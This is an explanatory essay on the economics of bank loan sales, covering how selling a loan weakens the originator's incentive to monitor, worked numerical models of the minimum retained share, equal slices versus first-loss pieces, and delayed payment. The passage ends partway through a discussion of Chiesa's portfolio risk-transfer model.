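# Loan sales and the originator's incentive to monitor

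## Why selling a loan weakens the reason to monitor it

A bank that makes a loan (the originator) can sell it. The buyer pays cash now in return for some or all of the borrower's repayments, and normally has no claim on the bank if the borrower defaults. After the sale, the originator often still collects the payments, looks after the collateral and reads the borrower's accounts, but some or all of the loss from a default now falls on the buyer. The theory of loan sales is about what, if anything, keeps the originator doing this work properly.

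### Screening and monitoring

Lenders screen borrowers before making a loan, to assess how likely they are to repay, and monitor them afterward. Monitoring consists of costly checking and enforcement that make repayment more likely. Martinez-Miera (2025), in *Monitoring*, includes inspecting a firm's prospective cash flow, its balance sheet and its managers' conduct, and checking whether it keeps its covenants (promises in the loan contract, such as maintaining a minimum level of liquidity). According to *Bank monitoring*, a study of loans shared among several lenders, banks typically demand information from the borrower at least once a month, but only about 20 percent of loans involve a site visit or an outside appraisal. Banks check more when the borrower's finances get worse.

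When an originator sells a loan, it has finished screening the borrower, but the monitoring is still to come. The buyer cannot see whether the originator monitors and bears the cost if it doesn't, so the originator is tempted to save the effort. Economists call this temptation moral hazard. Gryglewicz, Mayer and Morellec, in *Screening and Monitoring Corporate Loans*, model both screening and monitoring as subject to it, and rightly, since a bank that expects to sell may screen carelessly too. After the sale, though, only monitoring can still change the outcome.

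### Why one bank monitors for many savers

Savers could lend to firms directly, so the existence of banks needs explaining. In 1984, Douglas Diamond proposed what became the standard explanation, and Diamond (1996), *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, reduced it to a small example.

A firm needs $1 million and can raise it only from 10,000 savers with $100 each. Its project will return $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and $1 million with probability 0.2, but only the firm sees the outcome. Finding out would cost each saver $200, twice what they lent, or $2 million in total, so nobody checks. The savers can only shut the firm down when it pays less than it owes, and because they cannot tell bad luck from cheating, they have to do so every time the project does badly. In this example, a shutdown leaves nothing for anyone. Since the savers are repaid only 80 percent of the time,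 they must charge 31.25 percent interest to earn an expected 5 percent.

One monitor acting for all the savers would cost $200, and could accept the $1 million in a bad year instead of destroying it. But the savers cannot see whether the monitor did its job. *Financial Intermediation and the Economy* (2022), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to Diamond's Nobel prize, describes this problem as "who should monitor the monitor." Diamond's solution is a bank that promises the savers a fixed repayment, faces closure if it breaks that promise, and keeps whatever is left over. A bank with a single loan gains nothing from this arrangement, because it fails as often as the borrower would have. A bank with two independent loans fails only if both go badly, a 4 percent chance, provided that the good loan can cover the shortfall on the bad one. The loan rate then falls to 18.875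 percent.

Monitoring benefits the banker only when exactly one loan fails. It then recovers that loan's $1 million, and the banker keeps what is left after the depositors are paid. At a loan rate of 18.75 percent, nothing is left, so the banker has no reason to monitor. At 18.875 percent, the remainder is just large enough to cover the $400 cost of monitoring two loans. If the bank sells the loans, the buyer receives the extra eighth of a percentage point that gave the banker a reason to monitor.

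### How a loan leaves the originator

*Banks and Loan Sales* (Gorton and Pennacchi 1990) describes a loan sale without recourse as one in which the bank sells a proportional claim on all or part of one loan's cash flow, and the buyer cannot return the loan if it defaults. The buyer ordinarily acquires no legal relationship with the borrower, so it cannot enforce the contract. *Loan Sales, Implicit Contracts, and Bank Structure* (Haubrich and Thomson 1993) calls this common form a participation and notes that the borrower often does not know about the sale. Rarer forms, the assignment and the novation, give the buyer some or all of the lender's rights.

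A syndicated loan has several lenders from the start. One of them, the lead arranger, organises the loan and usually monitors the borrower for the others, who may later sell their portions.

Securitization turns a pool of loans into securities that investors buy. The practice was new in the 1980s. Pavel and Phillis, in *Why commercial banks sell loans*, counted about $1 billion of securitized car loans in 1985 and $10 billion in 1986. In each of these arrangements, the lender best placed to monitor the loans may own only part of what its monitoring protects.

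### A market that should not have existed

Gorton and Pennacchi start from the paradox that banks were selling loans even though the best theories of why banks exist implied that they could not. Economists had explained banks by their credit assessment and monitoring, and thought banks had an incentive to do both because they held their loans until maturity. A bank that sold a loan would lose that incentive, and buyers would realise this and pay less for the loan. Outstanding sales of commercial and industrial loans by US banks nevertheless rose from $26.7 billion in the second quarter of 1983 to $290.9 billion in the third quarter of 1989.

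(Larger numbers are also in circulation. Pavel and Phillis give $258 billion for 1985 alone, when the amount outstanding at the end of the year was $75.7 billion. Theirs is a flow. In 1985, 80 percent of sale contracts ran for 90 days or less, so a bank could sell several short loans in a year with little outstanding at the end of it.)

The first loans that banks sold may have needed no monitoring, because they were very short claims on well-known firms. This is less plausible for later sales. By mid-1987 over half of the contracts ran for more than a year, and by the end of the decade investment-grade firms accounted for less than half of the loans. Gorton and Pennacchi add that an investor who had no use for the bank's services would do better to lend to the firm directly, since a direct lender has rights in a bankruptcy that the buyer of a participation lacks. Their own data provide only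 limited evidence that sold loans needed monitoring. The 872 sales they study, all by one large bank in 1987 and 1988, involved loans with an average maturity of 28 days, and it is not obvious how much monitoring a 28-day loan needs.

Haubrich and Thomson date the boom in loan sales to 1986–88 and its collapse to 1989–91, but the puzzle remains. Leveraged loans, which go to riskier and more indebted borrowers, have come to make up 43 percent of the syndicated market, and the University of Florida (2024) reported research in which banks closely monitored borrowers after selling most of the loan.

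### Why banks want to sell

Banks in the 1980s paid what Pavel and Phillis call regulatory taxes on every loan they kept. They had to hold part of their deposits at the central bank without earning interest. They had to fund part of each loan with shareholders' capital, which costs more than deposits, partly because interest is tax-deductible and the return to shareholders is not. They also paid a premium for deposit insurance. A bank avoided all these costs on a loan it removed from its balance sheet. Capital requirements at the time did not vary with risk, so a loan to a start-up needed as much capital as a Treasury security. Relative to what a loan earned, the costs were highest on the safest loans.

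Gorton and Pennacchi's assumptions allow a rough estimate of the burden. Their bank pays the market rate on deposits, which averages 7.29 percent, and holds 3 percent of them as reserves. Equity makes up 6 percent of its funding, corporate tax is 34 percent, and shareholders want perhaps 7 points more than the market rate. Funding a loan itself would therefore cost the bank about 8.4 percent a year, or about 7.7 percent if shareholders wanted no premium. The loans in the sample paid 7.53 percent, so the average loan would have lost money in either case if the bank had held it to maturity. Buyers accepted 7.41 percent, which left the bank a margin of 0.12 points when it sold the loan.

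Banks also sell loans because they need cash. In Haubrich and Thomson's account, banks with more good borrowers than deposits sell loans to banks with more deposits than borrowers. The evidence supports both motives but does not settle how much each matters. Haubrich and Thomson found that better-capitalised banks sold less, as the regulatory account predicts, but their estimates could not reproduce the market's rise and fall. Pavel and Phillis used data on 13,763 banks and concluded that regulatory taxes had an important effect, but that a bank's diversification and its advantage in originating and servicing loans mattered more.

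In *Loan Sales and the Cost of Bank Capital* (1988), Pennacchi argues that regulation and competition for funds push banks to sell loans, but moral hazard limits how much they can sell.

### What the originator loses by selling everything

Suppose a loan of 1 repays R = 1.10 if the borrower succeeds and C = 0.50 if the borrower defaults. Without monitoring, the borrower succeeds with probability p = 0.90. Monitoring raises that probability by Δ = 0.05 and costs the originator m = 0.01. Everyone is risk-neutral, and the risk-free interest rate is zero.

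| | Unmonitored | Monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Expected repayment | 0.90 × 1.10 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 1.04 | 0.95 × 1.10 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 1.07 |
| Cost of monitoring | 0 | 0.01 |
| Value after that cost | 1.04 | 1.06 |

Monitoring adds Δ(R − C) = 0.03 to the expected repayment, three times its cost of 0.01, so an originator that keeps the loan will monitor. If the originator sells the whole loan without recourse, it has already received the price. It would pay the 0.01 to monitor, but the extra 0.03 would go to the buyers, so it does not monitor. Buyers who paid 1.07 because they trusted it to monitor would lose 0.03 on average, so buyers who anticipate this pay 1.04.

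When buyers foresee that the originator will not monitor, the originator bears the loss. It ends up with 1.04, whereas it would have 1.07 − 0.01 = 1.06 if buyers could rely on it to monitor. It may still sell if relief from capital and reserve requirements is worth more than the 0.02 difference. Loans can therefore be sold despite moral hazard, but at the price of unmonitored loans, which for some borrowers will be too low to make lending worthwhile.

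### Two reasons to keep a share

The obvious remedy is for the originator to keep part of the loan. Economists have two easily confused explanations of why that might reassure a buyer.

Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, consider an entrepreneur who knows how good a project is and wants outsiders to fund it. Outsiders cannot tell good projects from bad ones, so they offer a price that reflects the average. That price attracts poor projects and drives away good ones, a problem known as adverse selection, and the market may fail altogether. But the entrepreneur can keep a fraction α of the shares. For someone who dislikes risk this is a sacrifice, and the sacrifice is worth making only if the project really is good. Investors can therefore infer quality from the stake. In the case that Leland and Pyle solve in full, and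 with interest again at zero, the market values the project above its cost by

−bZ[ln(1 − α) + α],

where b is the entrepreneur's aversion to risk and Z is the part of the project's risk that the market as a whole does not share. A stake of 20 percent signals a value 0.02bZ above cost, a stake of 50 percent 0.19bZ, and a stake of 90 percent 1.40bZ. The price of the signal is that entrepreneurs hold more of their own projects than they would if they could simply show what they know. Leland and Pyle suggest that the same reasoning applies to a financial intermediary, whose organisers vouch for the assets they have picked by investing in the firm themselves.

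In this model, nothing the entrepreneur does after the sale affects the project's quality, so the stake only conveys information about a quality that is already fixed. It does so only because holding the stake makes the entrepreneur worse off. If b is zero, the formula gives zero for every α, and investors learn nothing from the stake.

Moral hazard can arise even when the originator has no private information about the loan's quality. In the example above, everyone knows the loan's prospects with and without monitoring, but the buyers do not know whether the originator will monitor it. A retained share helps because it gives the originator more reason to monitor after the sale, even if the originator is indifferent to risk.

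Under both accounts, loans default less often when the originator keeps a larger share, so that pattern alone cannot distinguish them. The accounts differ in what happens if the originator's share later shrinks for a reason unrelated to the borrower. Under the signalling account, the loan stays as good as it was, but under the monitoring account it gets worse, because the originator receives less of the 0.03 and still pays the whole 0.01.

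## How large a share the originator must keep

An originator that keeps part of a loan will monitor only if its share of the benefit at least covers the whole cost of monitoring. Winton and Yerramilli derive the minimum share in *Monitoring in Originate-to-Distribute Lending* for a loan like the one in the example above, where spending m on monitoring raises the borrower's chance of success from p to p + Δ.

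### The incentive constraint

Let α be the share the originator keeps. If it monitors, it can expect

α[(p + Δ)R + (1 − p − Δ)C] − m,

and if it does not, it can expect

α[pR + (1 − p)C].

The price it received for the rest of the loan appears in neither line, because it keeps that money whatever it does next. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves αΔ(R − C) − m, so the originator monitors only if

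αΔ(R − C) ≥ m, or α ≥ m / [Δ(R − C)].

In the example this is 0.01 / 0.03, so the originator must keep at least one third. With exactly one third, it expects 0.357 − 0.01 = 0.347 if it monitors and 0.347 if it doesn't. Economists usually assume that an indifferent originator monitors, since a slightly larger share would make monitoring the better choice. The originator's monitoring adds 0.02 to the expected value of the buyers' two thirds, but they pay for this in advance by offering two thirds of 1.07 instead of two thirds of 1.04.

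The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Benefit of monitoring, Δ(R − C) | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 33% |
| Monitoring costs 0.02 instead of 0.01 | 0.030 | 67% |
| Monitoring adds 0.04 to the chance of success instead of 0.05 | 0.024 | 42% |
| The lender recovers 0.70 in a default instead of 0.50 | 0.020 | 50% |
| The loan repays 1.20 instead of 1.10 | 0.035 | 29% |

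If a loan ten times as large costs the same 0.01 to monitor, the lender needs to keep only 3.3 percent of it. Better collateral raises the share the lender must keep. It makes the loan safer, but the lender also loses less in a default and so gains less by preventing one. If the lender could recover 0.90, it would have to keep the whole loan to have a reason to monitor.

The borrower's chance of success without monitoring, p, does not appear in the constraint, but it can matter indirectly through the interest rate. In Winton and Yerramilli's model, the bank charges as much as the borrower will accept. Suppose the project yields 1.20 and the borrower wants to keep 0.095 on average. A borrower who expects monitoring will agree to repay 1.10. A borrower who expects no monitoring has a smaller chance of success and will agree to repay only about 1.094, which raises the required share from 33.3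 to 33.6 percent.

The threshold is sharp only because the cost of monitoring is fixed. Hu and Varas (2022), in *Intermediary Financing without Commitment*, let it vary, for instance with legal expenses or the cost of hiring loan officers, so that a bank with a larger share monitors more often. If the cost in the example were equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.02, an originator with a third of the loan would monitor half the time, and one with two thirds would always monitor. With 5 percent, the minimum that the Dodd-Frank Act set in the United States, it would monitor 7.5 percent of the time. At the fixed cost of 0.01 it would never monitor, because an equal slice of 5 percent earns it only 0.0015 from doing so. (A claim that absorbs the first losses gives a stronger incentive than an equal slice of the same size.)

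### What holding the share costs

Winton and Yerramilli model a bank's reasons to sell, whether a shortage of cash or the cost of capital, by assuming the bank values each unit of cash today at 1 + β and each unit of later repayment at 1.

If the originator keeps a third and monitors, it gets

(2/3)(1.07)(1 + β) + (1/3)(1.07) − 0.01 = 1.06 + 0.713β.

If the originator sells the whole loan and buyers expect no monitoring, it gets 1.04(1 + β). Keeping a third is better when 0.02 exceeds 0.327β, that is, when β is below about 0.061. At β = 0.03, the originator gets 1.081 by keeping a third and 1.071 by selling everything. At β = 0.10, it gets 1.131 by keeping a third and 1.144 by selling everything, so it sells everything and stops monitoring. In neither case would it keep more than a third, because a third is enough to make it monitor and a larger share would tie up more cash.

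On the rough figures given earlier for banks in the 1980s, a bank's own funds cost about 8.4 percent a year when the market rate was 7.29 percent, which implies a β of about 0.01 for a one-year loan. If the other numbers stayed the same, the loan would have to run for nearly six years before selling it unmonitored became the better choice. For a bank that urgently needed cash, a much shorter loan would be enough.

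If buyers trusted the originator to monitor, they would pay 1.07 for the whole loan, and the originator would end up with 1.06 + 1.07β. Because they don't, the originator loses 0.357β. At β = 0.03 this loss is 0.011, slightly more than the cost of monitoring, so the originator has good reason to look for a cheaper way to convince them.

The share an originator chooses can therefore differ from the share it would need. If β is 0.03, the originator keeps 40 percent of the loan when monitoring costs 0.012 and just under half when it costs 0.0149. Above that cost, holding the required share costs more than monitoring is worth, so the originator keeps nothing. A small share may mean either that monitoring is cheap or that the originator does not intend to do much of it.

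Gryglewicz, Mayer and Morellec (2024) reach a similar result in *The Dynamics of Loan Sales and Lender Incentives*, the published version of their paper on screening and monitoring. In their model, the lender decides how hard to monitor, and the share it keeps at the start can rise or fall as monitoring becomes more costly. The share is lower when the cost of capital is higher or the borrower is riskier, though a cautious buyer might hope the lender would keep more of a riskier loan. Such a loan is likely to default sooner, so a stake in it gives the lender less to protect, which makes motivating the lender harder and less worthwhile.

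### Why the monitor must put in its own money

So far the example has assumed that monitoring makes repayment more likely. Holmstrom and Tirole (1997), in *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector*, explain why it might. In their model, the borrower is an entrepreneur who can run a project diligently or neglect it. Neglect lowers the chance of success but gives the entrepreneur a private benefit, such as an easier life or a pet project, that the lenders do not share. Without monitoring, the entrepreneur can enjoy a large private benefit, B. A monitor that spends m can rule out the worst kind of neglect, for example by enforcing covenants, and leave only a smaller private benefit, b.

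Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 130 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if the entrepreneur is diligent and 0.6 otherwise. Suppose also that B is 15, b is 9 and m is 7.5, and that ordinary investors need only break even on average. A diligently run project is worth 117 on average. A neglected one is worth at most 78 + 15 = 93, which is less than its cost, so nobody should finance it.

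Diligence raises the chance of success by 0.3, so an unmonitored entrepreneur must receive at least 15 / 0.3 = 50 on success to prefer it. A monitored entrepreneur needs only 9 / 0.3 = 30. Nobody can see whether the monitor spent the 7.5 on monitoring, so it must also receive at least 7.5 / 0.3 = 25 on success to be willing to spend it.

| | No monitor | With a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur's smallest payoff on success | 50 | 30 |
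| Monitor's smallest payoff on success | none | 25 |
| Left for outside investors on success | 80 | 75 |
| Most that outside investors will lend | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 |
| Monitor's own money | none | 15 |
| What the entrepreneur must supply | 28 | 17.5 |

The monitor's payoff must satisfy the incentive constraint from the loan example, written in another form. The lenders together receive 100 on success and nothing on failure, so the monitor must keep a share of at least 7.5 / (0.3 × 100), or 25 percent.

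With these numbers, outside investors will lend less to a monitored firm than to an unmonitored one, 67.5 against 72, because the monitor's pay takes more out of the project's returns than monitoring frees up for investors. Monitoring helps only because the monitor also lends. It expects to receive 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 and spends 7.5, which leaves an expected surplus of 15. Monitors compete for this surplus by putting their own money into the project, and if competition eliminates it entirely, each one puts in 15.

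Holmstrom and Tirole are explicit that the monitor's incentive comes from the 25 it receives if the project succeeds, not from the 15 it contributes. The contribution only determines its rate of return. If monitors' capital is scarce enough to earn an expected 1.8 for every 1 invested, instead of 1.5, the monitor puts in only 12.5 for the same payoff and works just as hard. A buyer who wants to know whether a lender will monitor should therefore look at how much the lender loses if the borrower fails. The amount the lender originally paid may be a poor guide to that.

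### Which borrowers get finance

In the table, a firm with at least 28 units of its own money can borrow directly from investors, and prefers to because monitors charge more. A firm with between 17.5 and 28 can borrow only if a monitor also lends to it. A firm with less than 17.5 cannot borrow at all, even though its project is worth more than it costs. Borrowing more from the monitor would not help, because at the monitor's higher rate each extra unit reduces what investors will lend by more than one unit.

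The theory of loan sales applies to firms in the middle group. Holmstrom and Tirole describe two ways to finance these firms. Investors can deposit money in a bank, which lends it to the firm along with its own money, or they can lend to the firm directly once they see that an informed lender has taken a large enough stake. Economists call the second arrangement certification, and Hu and Varas give the lead bank of a syndicated loan as an example. An originator that keeps a quarter of a loan and sells the rest is certifying it in this sense.

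In the model, both arrangements finance the same firms on the same terms, but a regulator would see very different solvency ratios (a bank's own capital divided by its total funds). A certifier that takes no deposits has a ratio of 1, the highest possible, even if its stake in the loans it certifies is too small to make monitoring them worthwhile, so buyers of a loan learn little from the seller's overall capital about whether it will monitor.

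Certification also lets a monitor spread its capital over more loans. A lender with 150 of its own could certify ten of these loans by putting 15 into each. If it had to lend the full 82.5 itself each time, it could finance only one.

When monitors lose capital, the weakest firms lose funding first. If the monitor's contribution falls from 15 to 12.5, a firm needs 20 of its own instead of 17.5, so firms with between 17.5 and 20 can no longer borrow. Holmstrom and Tirole compare this with the Scandinavian banking crisis of the early 1990s. Banks had lent too much and had to cut back, and the gap between lending and deposit rates widened, as the model predicts. Their other evidence is anecdotal, and they warn that a recession changes many things at once. Caballero's 2026 lecture slides, *The Credit Crunch*, list the effect of Silicon Valley Bank's failure on small businesses as a possible application.

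If firms can choose how closely a lender monitors them, those with more money of their own will choose lighter monitoring, and the lender can then hold a smaller stake. Holmstrom and Tirole think this is why commercial banks, which monitor fairly lightly, can operate with much less capital than venture capitalists, who are closely involved in running the firms they finance. A larger stake can also be worse for the borrower. Hu and Varas point out that a bank holding the whole loan may monitor too much, because it ignores the private benefits that its monitoring takes away from the entrepreneur.

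### What a stake does not prove

In Holmstrom and Tirole's model, a lender that spends money on monitoring always prevents the borrower's worst kind of neglect. Investors in the model therefore learn all they need to know from the size of the lender's stake. In practice, they would also want to know whether the lender is good at monitoring.

Buyers can learn little from the stake about whether the originator is able to monitor, as the loan example shows. Suppose an originator cannot monitor at all, but buyers assume that it can. It keeps one third, sells the rest at a price based on 1.07 and does not monitor. Its own third is worth a third of 1.04, and it saves the 0.01 cost of monitoring. It ends up with 1.06 + 0.713β, exactly what a capable originator gets by monitoring. If β is below 0.061, this is also more than it could get by selling the whole loan honestly. The buyers lose 0.02 on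 average. At β = 0.03, a required stake of half the loan would be just enough to make the imitation unprofitable, while a capable originator would still gain from monitoring. The larger stake would then serve as a signal of the kind Leland and Pyle describe, rather than as an incentive to monitor, and a capable originator would also bear the cost of holding it.

An originator can also overestimate how much its monitoring helps. If it believes that monitoring adds 0.05 to the chance of success when it really adds 0.01, it will spend the money in good faith, and the loan will be worth 1.046 instead of 1.07. It bears a third of that shortfall, so it has some reason to notice its mistake eventually, but this does not help the buyers of the first loans.

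Holmstrom and Tirole also assume that all of a monitor's projects succeed or fail together, which limits how far their result applies to real banks. This assumption rules out Diamond's solution, a bank that needs little capital because it holds many independent loans. They call the assumption unrealistic and say they made it to avoid the equally unrealistic conclusion that monitors need no capital at all. A well-diversified bank might need a smaller stake than the formula requires.

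Holmstrom and Tirole regard the other assumption, that the monitor is a single person investing their own money, as their most important caveat. The people who monitor loans at a bank are mostly employees, and a loan officer does not lose a third of the loan when it defaults. Their preferred answer is that managers enjoy benefits that grow with the funds they manage, and so do not want to see those funds lost. This is plausible for senior managers but less so for the person who reads the borrower's accounts each month. Even if the bank's owners have the right incentive, they still have to give their staff a reason to monitor.

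The originator's retained share is useful to buyers only if the originator still holds it when the time comes to monitor, and an originator that is free to sell the share later may no longer hold it by then.

### When sales make a bank more careful

*Loan Sales and Screening Incentives* (Bester, Gehrig and Stenbacka, 2012) argues that a bank does not always put less effort into screening when it sells more, an exception to the pattern suggested above. In the model, the bank tests applicants before lending and makes two kinds of mistake, rejecting good borrowers and accepting bad ones. Effort can reduce both. After lending, the bank privately learns which kind of borrower it has. It also sometimes runs short of cash, which makes a loan on its books worth much less to it.

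If there is a market for loans, the bank always sells the bad ones and sells the good ones only when it needs cash. Buyers cannot tell good loans from bad, so they pay a price that reflects the mixture.

Suppose a good loan of 1 repays 1.20 and a bad one repays nothing. The bank is short of cash 30 percent of the time, and then values a loan it holds at half of its repayment. If three quarters of the loans for sale are good, buyers pay 0.90. The market changes what it is worth to avoid each mistake:

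- Accepting one more good borrower earns the bank 0.7 × 1.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.02 if it cannot sell, and 0.7 × 1.20 + 0.3 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.11 if it can.
- Turning away one more bad borrower saves the bank 1 if it cannot sell, and only 0.10 if it can.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants are good, and extra effort makes the bank one percentage point more accurate, so that it accepts 8 more good borrowers and rejects 2 more bad ones. At the prices above, this is worth 2.16 to a bank that cannot sell its loans and 1.08 to one that can, so being able to sell halves the reward for screening. But it raises the reward from 0.16 to 0.88 if the effort only helps the bank find good borrowers, and lowers it from 2 to 0.20 if the effort only helps the bank avoid bad ones.

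In Bester and colleagues' results, loan sales generally strengthen screening when its main use is to find good borrowers whose loans the bank will mostly keep, and weaken it when its main use is to keep out bad borrowers. When screening effort reduces rejections of good borrowers and approvals of bad ones equally, sales help only if cash shortages are both frequent and costly. A bank that sells every loan regardless has no reason to screen.

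How a bank makes lending decisions can also affect whether being able to sell loans strengthens or weakens its incentive to add loan officers. If several officers must all approve a loan, adding another mostly weeds out bad borrowers, and a bank that cannot sell its loans has more reason to do so. If one officer's approval is enough, adding another mostly finds good borrowers, and a bank that can sell its loans has more reason to do so. When lenders share lists of past defaulters, weeding out bad borrowers becomes less valuable because the lists already identify many of them.

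Bester and colleagues think that finding good borrowers is the more important use of screening in practice, but their evidence is weak. They note that banks still hold many loans and have not stopped screening, but banks could have other reasons for both. They also cite Berndt and Gupta's finding that borrowers whose loans traded actively later underperformed similar firms by about 9 percent a year for three years, but this is easier to explain if sales make lenders careless. Bester and colleagues' result also depends on opaque prices. If well-informed investors could recognise a good loan, the bank would receive a fair price for it and have less need to keep it.

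Their argument replaces the monitoring stage of an earlier model with a screening stage, and the bank does nothing for a loan after selling it. The argument therefore does not explain why a bank would monitor loans it has sold. A bank that behaved this way would have a strong incentive to monitor the good loans it kept but none to monitor the ones it sold.

The case for making banks keep a fixed part of every loan depends on how loan sales affect screening. Such a rule would help if sales were weakening a bank's screening, but if sales were strengthening it, the rule would make both the loans the bank keeps and the loans it sells worse. Winton and Yerramilli object to a uniform minimum for a different reason. Banks able to commit to a share already choose one to suit the loan, so the rule would make some of them keep more than they need and have no effect on the rest.

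## What the originator should keep: an equal slice, the first loss, or control of the loan

In the running example, the originator monitors only if it is at least 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20 better off when the borrower repays than when the borrower defaults. An equal slice of one third provides exactly that difference, because a third of 1.10 is 0.20 more than a third of 0.50. Other claims on the same loan also provide a difference of 0.20.

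Suppose the buyers take the first 0.90 of whatever the borrower repays, and the originator keeps anything above that. The originator then has a first-loss piece, since the buyers lose nothing until the originator's claim is gone. If the originator instead keeps the first 0.70 and sells the rest, it has the senior claim.

| What the originator keeps | If the borrower succeeds | If the borrower defaults | Value if monitored |
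|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slice of one third | 0.367 | 0.167 | 0.357 |
| First-loss piece behind the buyers' 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Senior claim to the first 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

All three claims give the originator the same incentive to monitor, but the first-loss piece ties up the least value. It is worth 0.167 less than the equal slice, a difference equal to a third of the 0.50 that lenders recover in a default. An originator with an equal slice receives this 0.167 whether or not the loan defaults, so the amount does not affect its decision to monitor.

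As before, the bank values each unit of cash today at 1 + β. Selling a senior claim for 0.88 and keeping the first loss gives it 1.06 + 0.88β, compared with 1.06 + 0.713β for keeping an equal slice. At β = 0.10, selling the whole loan unmonitored gives the bank 1.144, which is more than it gets by keeping an equal slice but less than the 1.148 it gets by keeping the first loss. Selling everything is better than keeping the first loss only when β exceeds 0.125, about twice the limit for equal slices.

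This advantage depends on why the bank wants to sell. A bank short of cash benefits because one claim ties up 0.19 and the other 0.357. A bank short of capital to absorb losses gains much less from the switch, because it loses 0.20 in a default in every row of the table.

Gornall argues in *Safe Assets and Dangerous Liabilities* that banks should be senior to a firm's other lenders. He accepts that a junior loan may motivate a bank more strongly than a senior loan of the same size. But banks rely heavily on borrowed money, and senior loans make their portfolios less volatile, which reduces the banks' own risk of getting into trouble. In his model, this lowers firms' total borrowing costs even when seniority creates some moral hazard.

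The American rules that implement the Dodd-Frank minimum of 5 percent let issuers of securities keep it as an equal slice or a first-loss piece. Even as a first-loss piece, a 5 percent stake in this loan would earn the originator only 0.0028 from monitoring.

### Why banks sold equal slices anyway

In *Loan Sales and the Cost of Bank Capital*, Pennacchi looked for the contract between bank and buyer that best limits moral hazard, both with and without recourse to the bank. Gorton and Pennacchi later extended his model but considered only proportional splits, because regulation ruled out other ways of selling commercial and industrial loans. A bank could not guarantee a loan it wanted to remove from its balance sheet, and the contract had to avoid looking like a security, or securities law would apply.

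A first-loss piece works much like a guarantee, because the originator covers the first 0.20 of any loss. Regulators had some reason to object, because capital requirements at the time ignored risk. A bank that swapped its equal slice for a first-loss piece could have cut its required capital by almost half without reducing what it stood to lose in a default.

In the extended model, the bank chooses how much of the loan to sell and how closely to monitor. Each extra unit of monitoring cuts the remaining expected loss by the same percentage, so the benefit shrinks as the bank does more, and the bank stops when its own share of the next benefit no longer covers the cost. If it offers no guarantee, the fraction it sells is roughly

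k / (k + s),

where k is the extra cost of funding the loan itself instead of at the market rate, and s is the expected loss on the loan once the bank has chosen how much to monitor. If both are 1 percent, the bank sells about half. It sells about 80 percent of a loan with an expected loss of 0.25 percent, but only about a fifth of one with an expected loss of 4 percent.

In the first of these cases, the bank would have reduced the expected loss to 0.5 percent if it had kept the whole loan. Because it keeps only half, it stops monitoring when the expected loss is still 1 percent. Buyers pay less as a result, but the bank saves about 0.5 percent in funding costs and 0.35 percent in monitoring costs, which together outweigh the extra loss. Chiesa (2008), in *Optimal credit risk transfer, monitored finance, and banks*, likewise describes the bank in Pennacchi's 1988 model as selling part of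 the loan and monitoring less than would be best.

### When the first-loss piece stops working

A first-loss piece motivates the originator to monitor only until losses use it up. This problem does not appear in the running example, because a single loan either succeeds or defaults.

Suppose a bank sells a pool of such loans, large enough that good and bad luck with individual borrowers cancels out, and promises the buyers the first 1.06 per loan. In an ordinary year, the pool repays 1.07 per loan if the bank monitors and 1.04 if it doesn't, so the bank gets 0.01 by monitoring, which just covers the cost, and nothing otherwise. Now suppose that in a downturn 40 percent of unmonitored borrowers default, but only 30 percent of monitored ones. Monitoring raises the repayment from 0.86 to 0.92 per loan, twice the benefit of an ordinary year, but the buyers receive the whole increase. A bank that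 sees the downturn coming therefore stops monitoring when monitoring is most valuable. With an equal slice of one third, it would get 0.02 per loan from monitoring in the downturn and would continue.

A bank that keeps the first-loss piece may also be tempted to gamble. Suppose the borrower on a single loan gets into trouble before the loan matures. The bank can call in the loan now and recover 0.80, or give the borrower more time, with a 30 percent chance of recovering 1.10 and a 70 percent chance of recovering 0.50. Waiting is worth 0.68 on average, so the bank should call in the loan. But if the buyers have the first claim to 0.90, the bank gets nothing by calling it in and an average of 0.06 by waiting. The buyers lose 0.18 on average from the delay. A bank with an equal slice of one third would get 0.267 by calling in the loan and 0.227 by waiting, so it would call in the loan.

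An equal slice costs the bank more to hold, but it gives the bank the same incentives as the buyers in every decision about the loan, including those nobody anticipated when writing the contract.

### Paying the originator later

Buyers can also hold back part of the price until they have seen how the loans perform. In *Optimal Securitization with Moral Hazard* (2012), Hartman-Glaser, Piskorski and Tchistyi model a mortgage lender that can put effort into screening borrowers before it sells the loans. In their model, the best contract for investors pays the lender once, after a waiting period. The timing of this payment makes the lender screen borrowers carefully, and the wait can be short even if the mortgages last for decades.

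A short wait might be enough. Suppose screening costs 0.01 per loan and cuts the chance of a default in the first year from 6 to 2 percent. If buyers pay the lender a bonus after one year for each loan that has not defaulted, the bonus must be 0.25 to cover the cost of screening, because 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. At the same yearly default rates, about 90 percent of screened loans and 73 percent of unscreened ones would survive five years, so a bonus of 0.06 would be enough, but the lender would wait five times as long for it.

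With a pool of 100 loans, the buyers can pay one bonus after a year if no more than three borrowers have defaulted. If defaults are independent, a screened pool passes this test about 86 percent of the time and an unscreened pool 14 percent. A bonus of 1.4 for the whole pool, or 0.014 per loan, is enough to make screening worthwhile. Hartman-Glaser and his co-authors also find in their model that pooling helps because investors learn about the lender's effort sooner, and that a first-loss piece comes very close to the best contract.

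Delayed payment is easier to use with their lender because it finishes its work before it sells, and first-year defaults are evidence of how well it screened. A lender that must keep monitoring for ten years would have no reason to continue once it was paid at the end of year one, so the buyers would have to hold back part of the price for as long as they wanted it to monitor.

Banks in the 1980s sometimes sold short "strips" of longer loans. The buyer bore the risk of default until the strip matured, and the bank bore it afterwards if it had committed to refinancing the borrower. This gave the bank a reason to care about the later years of the loan, but not about a default before the strip matured.

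### Transferring the risk of a whole portfolio

A test based on defaults in a pool rewards a lender for a good economy as well as for careful work. Chiesa builds her model around this problem. In it, every loan succeeds in an upturn, whether or not the bank has monitored it. Monitoring matters only in a downturn, when it reduces defaults but does not eliminate them.

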